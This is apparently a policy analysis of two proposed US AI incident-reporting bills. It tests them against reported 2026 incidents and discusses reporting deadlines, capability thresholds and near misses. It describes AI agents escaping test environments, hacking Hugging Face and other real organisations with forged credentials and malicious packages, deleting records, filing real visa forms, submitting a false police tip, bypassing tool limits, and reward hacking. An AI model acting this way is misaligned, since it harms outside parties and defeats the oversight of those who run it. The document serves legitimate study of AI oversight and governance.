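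The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face's own analysis found more than 17,600 hacking actions in an attack that ran from 9 to 13 July. Over the following days the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

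Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

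Counting from 20 July, any report required under the FRONTIER Act would have been due by 23 July, and the report required under Moran's bill by 27 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before either date, so it might seem that a reporting law would have made no difference.

But in late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent reach the internet against the rules and exchange messages through a channel that wasn't meant for communication. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant those messages were. The first such activity came during training, so the evaluation exception would probably not have applied, and getting onto the internet without authorisation fits category (A) well. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's knowledge, Moran's bill would have required a report in early June, about a month before the attack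 on Hugging Face. Having to write the report might have led someone at OpenAI to ask what the agents were doing, though nobody can say whether Commerce would have done anything useful with it.

The July intrusion also falls under category (A). The tests were not designed to elicit an attack on Hugging Face, and it would be hard to maintain that such an attack arose "solely" from the test, though OpenAI could have argued that the exception applied because the tests were designed to elicit hacking.

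It is less certain whether the incident would count under the FRONTIER Act. The damage was far below the catastrophic threshold, and the agents took data and credentials from Hugging Face, not a frontier model's weights. The deception trigger might apply, because the agents used forged credentials against OpenAI's own controls, but OpenAI would have had to conclude that this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. As for loss of control, most people would say that happened, because the agents spent days attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge. A lawyer could reply that OpenAI was always able to stop them and began doing so once it noticed.

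### Anthropic's models in outside systems

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself after searching its own records, and later found a fourth.

All four happened in exercises from the same outside supplier. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but someone had configured the exercise wrongly and the internet was open. Anthropic described the consequences in September:

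- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
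- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic didn't discover the January case until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) but missed a set containing this case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A seven-day deadline can't help with an incident the developer hasn't noticed, and neither bill explicitly requires developers to search their old records.

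Anthropic would have had a better claim to Moran's exception than OpenAI. The exercises were meant to make models break into computers, the copies under test weren't serving customers, and Anthropic thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. But there are good answers to each point. The supplier designed the exercises to elicit an attack on an imaginary company, and the configuration error contributed to the result, so the evaluation wasn't the sole cause. Some of the models were also products Anthropic had released. The hardest question is whether the behaviour was "indicative". When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This suggests a persistent tendency, but Anthropic was cautious about applying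 simulation results to the real world.

The FRONTIER Act would probably not have required a report unless Commerce interpreted "loss of control" broadly. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, which rules out the deception trigger, and the models kept working on the exercises they had been given. These were control incidents under the October guidance because nobody had told the models to attack real companies. The agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example of a control incident.

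An agent can also cause a control incident without escaping, by using access it was given in ways that weren't authorised. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

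The table applies each definition to the two main cases, assuming that Commerce had designated the models under Moran's bill and that they all exceeded the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

| Definition | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models in outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act, category (A): undermining control | Yes | Probably, but Anthropic could claim the exception |
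| AI Incident Reporting Act, category (B): weights | Not on the losses described | Not on the losses described |
| FRONTIER Act: weights | Not on the losses described | Not on the losses described |
| FRONTIER Act: catastrophic harm | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: loss of control | Only if the phrase covers agents that the developer could still stop | Only on a broad reading |
| FRONTIER Act: deception | Arguable | No |
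| October guidance: control incident | Yes | Yes |

Houchin argued for the FRONTIER Act by pointing to a model that had escaped its developer's testing environment, yet a company in the same position could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report. Defining "loss of control" the same way as a control incident would fix most of the problem.

### Too many reports or too few?

One objection to category (A) is that Commerce would receive too many trivial reports, because models often cheat in small ways. OpenAI reports that current models still engage in *reward hacking*, or completing a task in an unintended way to get a better score, and that most instances are simple shortcuts such as finding the answer on a public website. Some instances involve misleading an operator or getting around a rule. If just one in 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained a small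 deception of this kind, that company alone would have about 48,000 to report. This rate is hypothetical, but it isn't high. An official reading that many reports could easily miss the one about an agent in another company's servers.

Moran's bill partly addresses this objection. Commerce would have to write rules that "minimize unnecessary ambiguity, duplication, and undue reporting burden" as far as practicable, so it could let companies group similar episodes in one report. Category (A) also ends with behaviour that would "otherwise undermine" human control, which implies that the earlier items count because they undermine control too. On that reading, a chatbot that falsely claims to have checked its arithmetic would fall outside the category. But Commerce probably couldn't exempt minor attempts to evade oversight from reporting altogether, because the bill makes any such attempt reportable.

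Minor incidents can still be informative. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier published reports on its models, and officials might anticipate a large incident from a rise in small ones. This supports collecting minor incidents in a periodic summary, not requiring a separate report on each within seven days. The simplest amendment would be to add the word "significant", as the October guidance does, and have Commerce publish examples. The word would be vague at first, because the agencies have left a scoring system for severity to future work.

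The opposite objection is that companies would report too little, because they would decide for themselves whether a test had elicited the behaviour. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could describe nearly all its internal tests as designed to elicit misbehaviour and conclude that none of the results were indicative.

A company could also make an honest mistake. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to operational failures", because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. By September, after more careful analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that their behaviour was misaligned. It said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. A company that had to decide within seven days whether a model was "attempting" to gain unauthorised access might have reached the same conclusion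 as Anthropic did in July and filed no report.

The exception is narrow, which partly answers this objection. A company has to satisfy all three conditions, and Commerce could inspect its records to check compliance. But inspection works only if officials know where to look, and they would have no reason to look into an incident that a company had wrongly classified as exempt. The bill doesn't expressly require companies to keep a record of what they decided not to report. Commerce could probably add that requirement by regulation, and it should. A one-line entry for each serious episode, giving the date, the model and the reason for the exemption, would take little effort and give inspectors a place to start.

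## Dangerous capabilities and near misses as reportable events

Under the bill Moran introduced in the House, a company could have to file a report even if nothing has gone wrong, because categories (C), (D) and (E) concern what a model can do. If a test shows that an unreleased model can take over a power station's control systems, the company would have to report it within a week of the test, even if no one ever uses the model that way.

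Requiring reports of dangerous capabilities goes well beyond current law and the usual idea of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts only events that caused real-world harm or could have, which excludes a hacking ability that nobody has used. Reporting such an ability is still useful because officials can act before anyone uses it, for example by warning utilities or getting vulnerable software repaired.

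Category (A)'s exception for evaluations doesn't apply to these three categories. That makes sense, since companies mostly find dangerous capabilities by testing for them.

### Hacking ability and Claude Mythos Preview

Category (C) covers capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks on important software, widely used digital infrastructure, industrial systems or critical infrastructure. Examples include discovering vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), exploiting them, chaining several together, and turning them into weapons, "at a scale, speed, or level of sophistication" that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety.

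That last phrase comes at the end of a list beginning with "including", so it might limit the whole category or only the examples. If it limits only the examples, any material help with attacking important software is reportable, however slow or crude, and most coding assistants would qualify. The drafters almost certainly meant it to limit the whole category.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of category (C), because its reported capabilities cover most of the category's examples. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and, because of its hacking ability, gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and chained several flaws into longer attacks, all without human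 direction.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

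The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect the money spent looking for flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

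Anthropic would still have had to report, assuming Commerce had designated the model. The bill joins its examples with "or", so exploitation alone is enough.

It is much harder to say which earlier models would have qualified, because "materially" needs a baseline and the bill doesn't specify one. If the comparison is with an attacker who has no AI at all, the category includes much earlier models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes sophisticated hacking ability in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

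If a model's danger is measured against the tools attackers already have, Commerce gets fewer and better reports. But once one company releases a dangerous model to everyone, a rival's equally dangerous model adds little to what attackers can do, so the rival could argue that it has nothing to report.

A fixed set of tasks would avoid both problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Commerce could treat the first success on a task like that as reportable. It would have to replace the tasks as models mastered them, which may not take long, because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

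Commerce would also have to say whether "capabilities" means what the model can do with its safeguards or without them. A model might refuse every customer who asks for attack code and still be able to write it. Defining capabilities without safeguards is better, because a thief who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Category (D) concerns models that help build better models. The worry is that each model could speed up work on the next, until progress becomes too fast for anyone to check. A company would have to report evidence that a covered model, "when unprompted", has demonstrated the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research and related work. This duty would apply only if the company knows or reasonably believes that the ability could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

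The closest thing to a test case is a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

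The estimate is uncertain because the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A year's progress would take about eleven months at the low end of that range and about four at the high end. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

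Doubling the speed of research is surely "material", while a 10% increase probably isn't. But the phrase "when unprompted" might exclude AI's effect on research speed from the bill entirely. Researchers usually get help from a model by asking it to write code, run an experiment or find out why one failed, and all of that is prompted if the phrase is read literally. On that reading, AI could make a company's research ten times faster and the company would have nothing to report under category (D), so long as a person had typed each request.

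"Unprompted" could also be read more generously to mean without detailed direction, which would cover a model that chooses and runs experiments toward a goal set by a researcher. The drafters probably wanted something closer to this, since a model that secretly started its own research would often fall under category (A) anyway. But they didn't write that, and replacing "when unprompted" with "with limited human direction" would resolve the ambiguity.

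Anthropic's safety policy shows another gap. It sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its published safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

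As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, but the difference between them would matter under category (D). The category requires evidence that *a covered model* has *demonstrated* the ability, so a forecast about future models would not qualify. A company could therefore tell investors that it had crossed its own safety threshold without having to tell Commerce. Officials could read the investor document, but they wouldn't get the evidence behind it. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to report any finding that they have met one of their own published safety thresholds.

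### Weapons, and anything else Commerce adds

Category (E) applies a similar formula to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It concerns *uplift*, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without it. The bill counts uplift to people "that would not otherwise possess such capabilities". For example, a test would show such uplift if beginners given a company's model got much further with a weapons-related task than beginners given only a search engine.

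If the model only saves an experienced weapons scientist a few weeks, the company could argue that the scientist already had the capability. But the next words refer to scale, speed and sophistication, so perhaps someone who can make a little of a substance slowly doesn't "otherwise possess" the capability to make a lot of it quickly. The sentence allows either reading, and Commerce would need to choose one, because helping experts could be at least as dangerous as helping beginners.

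Category (G) lets Commerce add "any other capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" relating to serious harm to national security or public safety. Commerce could use this to cover research help that people asked for. But it has to act by rulemaking, so it couldn't respond to an unexpected development by requiring reports the same week.

### When the seven days begin

The deadline runs from the day the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity "has occurred". That works for a break-in, but a capability usually improves from one version of a model to the next, so somebody has to decide when it has become dangerous enough to report.

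Epoch AI lists scores for three Anthropic models on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete simulated attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 fully succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. These scores do not show where the threshold for "materially" lies. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one that was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking and a much stronger one that Anthropic released to its partners in April. If the early version already met category (C), the seven days began before Anthropic had finished the model it later announced, and OpenAI would presumably have had to report GPT-5.5 as well.

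The acceleration of Anthropic's research makes a longer example. Set aside the problem with "unprompted" and consider three possible starting dates:

- **15 July.** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of this date had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.
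- **August.** Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.
- **10 November.** Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

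July is too early, because METR formed its view months later and the deadline depends on what the developer believed at the time. August is the strongest candidate, because Category (D) requires only that the acceleration be material, and 1.97 is material by any ordinary standard. But a company that defined "materially" by its own threshold would have waited for the November decision and filed by 17 November, about three months later, and could have defended each step.

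What a company reasonably believes also depends on how well it measures, so a company with poor measurements could honestly go on believing that nothing reportable had happened. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report, partly because its argument missed the possibility of substantial research acceleration and because it drew on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

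Moran's bill allows a report to give the "approximate period" in which the developer discovered the information, instead of a date. This helps a developer describe a gradual discovery, but it doesn't help the developer work out when the report is due.

Commerce could fix that in its guidelines by starting the seven-day period at the first test result above a published marker. It could also count the first internal document whose central estimate passes the marker. This would catch research acceleration better, because no single test measures it, but employees might then stop writing down their estimates. For hacking and weapons, which have good tests, the test result is the safer trigger.

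### Near misses

Category (F) covers some of the incidents that nearly happened. All of the following must be true:

1. An incident or harm of a type in categories (A) to (E) was "reasonably likely to occur".
2. It would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.
3. Only circumstances "unrelated to the safeguards, controls, or mitigations of the developer" prevented it.

The bill's examples of such circumstances are a third party's actions, a user's lack of skill or intent to do harm, and "other fortuity". Category (F) therefore covers incidents that were averted by luck, and it does not require a report if the developer's own safeguard stopped the incident.

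The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA instead defines a near miss as an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one, regardless of who or what prevented it. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, but the agencies recommend that companies decide in advance how to recognise near misses and score their severity. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the guidance also creates voluntary channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies.

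Both tests can be applied to a hypothetical event. A company leaves 2,000 copies of an agent repairing software over a weekend. An engineer has accidentally left an administrator's password in a file the agents can read, and the password gives access to the computers that store the company's model weights. In earlier runs, about one in twenty agents that found a password tried it. If many of the 2,000 copies open the file, at least one will almost certainly try the password.

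In the first version of the story, the company's nightly scan for exposed passwords finds the file on Saturday, before any agent has opened it, and cancels the password. In the second, there is no scan, but a power failure at the company's cloud supplier ends the run on Saturday. In the third, an agent tries the password, but the company's second lock, which requires a physical key, keeps it out.

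| What prevented the break-in | AI Incident Reporting Act | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The company's scan | No report | Near miss |
| The supplier's power failure | Report under category (F) | Near miss |
| The company's second lock | Report under category (A), because the agent made an attempt | At least a near miss |

The first two versions involve the same agents and the same mistake, but only the second requires a report. The third shows that category (F) matters less than it might seem, because category (A) already covers failed attempts by a model, and category (B) covers thefts of weights that had a credible prospect of success. The bill does not cover a dangerous situation that the company corrected before any human or AI exploited it.

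There is a reasonable case for leaving out near misses that a safeguard stopped, since the safeguard did its job. A large developer might cancel exposed passwords every week, and Commerce doesn't need to hear about each one. If companies have to report only the near misses where they escaped harm by luck, the reports will direct officials to places that had no working defence.

If four of a company's five safeguards fail but the fifth holds, the company may have nothing to report under category (F), even though other developers would want to know about the four failures. Hoefer argues that a collection of near misses can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them, whereas an accident shows only what failed once. Aviation regulators collect reports of close calls for similar reasons. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance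 think tank GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

The company would also decide what prevented the incident. Suppose an engineer who can't sleep looks at a screen and notices an agent opening the file. The company will call that monitoring, even if an official might call it luck. The word "only" favours the company, because category (F) doesn't apply if a safeguard contributed at all.

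A near miss can also be too minor for the bill to cover. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks like an actual control incident under the October guidance, rather than a near miss. It wouldn't qualify under category (F), because 20 unfinished visa forms don't pose a serious risk to the country. A report of it would still be valuable as evidence that a model will leave its practice environment when something breaks.

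The best rule would probably require companies to report promptly when luck alone prevented a serious incident, as category (F) does, and to list in a periodic summary the serious incidents that their own safeguards stopped. Commerce might be able to add the second requirement through category (G). But a company would object that Congress deliberately limited near misses to those averted by luck, so it would be safer for Congress to write the rule itself.

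The FRONTIER Act has no near-miss provision. The hypothetical event would very likely go unreported in all three versions, because nobody reached the weights and the developer kept control. State laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definitions.

### Capabilities under the FRONTIER Act

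None of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act is a capability. Under the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, Commerce would learn about capabilities by other means.

One is the *transparency report*, which a frontier developer would have to publish no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would have to include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment the developer had done under its published safety plan. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details, but Commerce would get the full text. Giving Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's members would probably have counted as deployment, so a report would have been due by 7 April.

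The other is the quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, which large frontier developers would send Commerce in confidence. This matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. As with Commerce's 2024 proposal, the drawback is delay. If a developer discovered a capability just after sending one summary, Commerce might not learn of it for nearly three months.

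The arrangement has more serious gaps than the delay. Developers in the bottom tier don't have to file summaries or publish a safety plan, so one of them could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview internally without ever having to tell Commerce what the model could do.

Category (D) is also largely missing, because a model that doubles the speed of AI research does not, by itself, do anything listed in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. A careful company might still discuss this speedup in its summary as a reason to expect more dangerous models soon, but the Act does not require it to.

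The quality of the summaries is also uncertain. The Act doesn't list what a summary must contain, and its rule against knowingly false statements applies only to transparency reports. General federal law against lying to government agencies would still apply, but it would do little to prevent vague summaries.

### One channel or two?

Moran's bill puts capabilities and incidents into the same reporting system with the same deadline, but there are good reasons to separate them. Officials who learn that an agent is loose in a hospital's network have to act within hours, and need to know which systems it has reached. When they learn instead that a model has become better at attacking hospital networks, they have weeks or months to help hospitals prepare, and need to know how the company tested the model and how it compares with earlier ones. If both reports arrive in the same inbox, the urgent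 one may wait behind a long technical one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, though it wants them to reinforce each other.

A regular schedule also solves the problem of the starting date, because nobody has to decide on which day a model became dangerous if the company describes the model's current abilities every three months. On a broad reading of category (C), nearly every new model from a leading company would now require a capability report, and officials might begin to treat these reports as a formality.

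The argument for a single channel is that it is faster. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and waiting for a quarterly report could have taken up to three months, nearly half of that lead. Some events also fit more than one category. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they revealed both a failure of control and an impressive ability to hack, and a company shouldn't be able to delay reporting the control failure by filing it with the hacking ability.

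On balance, capabilities belong in a regular report, with an exception for sudden jumps. A company would describe its models' abilities every quarter, and would have seven days to report any result that passed a threshold Commerce had already published, such as a first complete attack on a simulated industrial network. Neither bill combines the two. The FRONTIER Act includes the regular report but not the exception. Under Moran's bill, Commerce could accept a brief first notice and ask for details later, but it couldn't move capabilities to a quarterly schedule, because the bill requires every initial report within seven days at most.

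## What a report contains, when it is due and what Commerce does with it

Moran's bill would give a developer at most seven days to file its first report on an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours. Both deadlines would run from when the company knows or believes that something reportable has happened, so a company that takes months to notice an incident could still report it on time. After receiving the report, Commerce could question the company under Moran's bill but couldn't restrict its model. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce restrict the model in an extreme emergency but would give it little power to ask questions.

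### One incident under both bills

Suppose an engineer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an agent has copied a frontier model's weights to a rented server outside the company, and that the copy is still running. Both bills would require a report, assuming Commerce had designated the model under Moran's bill.

| Time | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | No fixed deadline | Report to law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
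| Thursday, 9 a.m. | No fixed deadline | Report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| The following Monday | Last day for the initial report to Commerce | Nothing further due |
| Within 48 hours of that report | Commerce informs ten congressional leaders, because the risk is ongoing | No notice to Congress |
| As facts emerge | The developer must file supplements | The developer can amend its report |
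| By the next 1 January, starting in 2028 | No yearly report | Commerce includes the incident in anonymised figures for Congress and the President |

Seven days is the maximum time for a report, and the bill Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives lets Commerce shorten it. The bill also tells Commerce to require "expedited reporting" of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but it doesn't say how fast an expedited report must be. If Commerce's rules don't set a deadline either, a company could argue that it had the full seven days to report a copy of its model running on a stranger's server, even though that is an ongoing risk.

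The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting the gravest cases, but its wording may send those reports to the wrong place. The 24-hour duty is to tell "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction", and the 72-hour duty to tell Commerce applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour duty. Under a literal reading, a company that told the local police about an incident that might kill someone would not have to tell Commerce at all. The sponsors surely wanted both reports. The local police may not know what to do about an escaped model, and the bill doesn't require them to pass the report on.

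The FRONTIER Act gives companies three days to report, down from 15 in the sponsors' June discussion draft. That is too short to find out why an agent copied the weights, but long enough to tell the government that it happened. Short deadlines can lead to mistakes in early reports, as Anthropic's change of mind about its July incidents shows, but both bills let companies correct them. Under Moran's bill, Commerce must also design the requirements for cases in which "relevant facts are incomplete", so a company would have little reason to delay a report until it was sure.

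The two bills also count the deadline from slightly different points. Moran's bill counts from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, and the FRONTIER Act from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Suppose the engineer had seen only an unexplained transfer on Monday, large enough to contain the weights, and the security team didn't conclude until Friday that it did contain them. Under Moran's bill, the company could say it didn't believe the weights had been taken until Friday. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could reply that the transfer itself was enough and that the report was due on Thursday. The FRONTIER Act's wording is better because a company can't postpone the deadline by putting off a conclusion.

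### What the developer would have to write

Moran's bill has the fuller list of contents. Each report would have to include the following, as far as the company knew it at the time:

- a description of the incident, behaviour or capability
- the date or approximate period of its discovery
- any known or suspected attacker, method of attack, vulnerability, safeguard failure or other cause
- any known or reasonably suspected implication for national security or public safety
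- anything else that Commerce decides to require

The FRONTIER Act requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reason it counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it is associated with the company's internal use of a model. Commerce could add to this by regulation but wouldn't have to. Until it did, a company could comply in three sentences: "An agent copied our model's weights to an outside server on 1 March. This is exfiltration of model weights. The agent was working for our own staff." Officials would first want to know whether the copy was still running, and they couldn't learn that from this report.

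Moran's bill requires a report to say when the company discovered the incident, and the FRONTIER Act requires it to say when the incident happened. Neither requires both dates, though a company might volunteer the other. Together they would show how long the company took to notice the incident, which is probably the best simple measure of how well it monitors its models. The omission is worse in the FRONTIER Act, because officials can't tell whether a company met the 72-hour deadline without knowing when it learned of the incident.

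The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA better shows what a useful report would draw on. According to Hoefer, it calls on companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the root cause. It also calls on them to write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before the system runs again. Commerce could ask for those documents through the open-ended item in either bill. A root-cause analysis can take weeks, so the documents would work poorly as first reports but very well as supplements.

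### What Congress would learn

When a report involves an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Moran's bill would give Commerce 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress: the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chairs of six committees. The House committees are Science, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence. The Senate committees are Commerce, Energy and Natural Resources, and Intelligence. The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees, so the minority would hear only through its leader. If the developer took the full seven days to report and Commerce took the full 48 hours, the ten members would hear about the escaped copy nine days after the engineer did.

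The bill would also require Commerce to inform the same ten people within 30 days of "receiving any report submitted under paragraph (2)". This provision is in subsection (c), where paragraph (2) deals with *supplemental* reports. Read literally, the 30-day requirement doesn't apply to initial reports, which seems to be a mistake in the wording.

This would have odd results. Suppose an agent breaks into a supplier's server and engineers shut it down within the hour. The 48-hour notice doesn't apply because the risk is over. Congress would hear nothing if the company filed one complete report, but the ten leaders would hear about a supplement to an incomplete one. The drafters may have meant to cite paragraph (2) of subsection (b), which lists the kinds of reportable activity, so that the notice would cover every report. Correcting the cross-reference would fix this, but Congress would have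 to decide whether its leaders want to hear about every minor deception that category (A) covers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get "anonymized and aggregated information" once a year, with trade secrets and security details removed. An incident that happened soon after one report could take almost a year to appear in the next. Anonymity is also hard to maintain when so few companies train frontier models. If one of them had a widely publicised accident, readers would recognise it in the report unless Commerce described it too vaguely to be useful. Congress would hear promptly about a particular company's model only if the Secretary issued an emergency order, which four committees would receive within three days.

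### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour that the company found in its own records. Two cases are useful for testing the deadlines because nobody outside the company learned of them for months.

In one incident, a model filed 20 visa applications on a live government website. Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. The State Department therefore learned of the May application at least 130 days after the model filed it.

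The other case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was dated 18 July, the police system flagged it as spam, and nobody investigated it.

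Anthropic detected the tip in late September, according to Hoefer. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

If the tip was reportable under both bills, most of the delay would have violated neither. From 18 July until late September, Anthropic didn't know about the tip and had no belief about it, so no deadline had started. Whether the remaining days would have violated either bill depends on when Anthropic found the tip and recognised it as reportable. If it found the tip on 30 September, the latest possible date, its report to Commerce would have been due on 3 October under the FRONTIER Act and on 7 October under Moran's bill. If it found the tip earlier and recognised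 it as reportable at once, both deadlines would have passed before it called the police.

The same applies to the visa applications. If Anthropic had found them on 7 October, it could have waited until 10 October to report them under the FRONTIER Act, or until 14 October under Moran's bill, even though the first application was by then more than four months old.

Neither bill would have helped the police directly, because neither requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. The State Department might have learned of the visa applications from Commerce, but the Philadelphia police would have heard only if an official decided to call them. Either bill could fill this gap with a sentence requiring developers to notify any organisation whose systems their model had entered or misused. That would probably help victims more than a faster report to Washington.

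The false tip probably falls outside both bills. The model used a public form that its instructions hadn't ruled out, so it is hard to say that it evaded oversight or gained unauthorised access. The visa case is stronger because the model left its practice environment, but it also used a public form. Neither case fits the FRONTIER Act's triggers, except on a very broad reading of "loss of control".

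Other behaviour in the same Anthropic report fits category (A) of Moran's bill much better. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said all the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Moran's bill might therefore have required a report within seven days about the use of link shorteners, but not about the fabrication of a witness in a murder case.

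### Should slow detection break the law?

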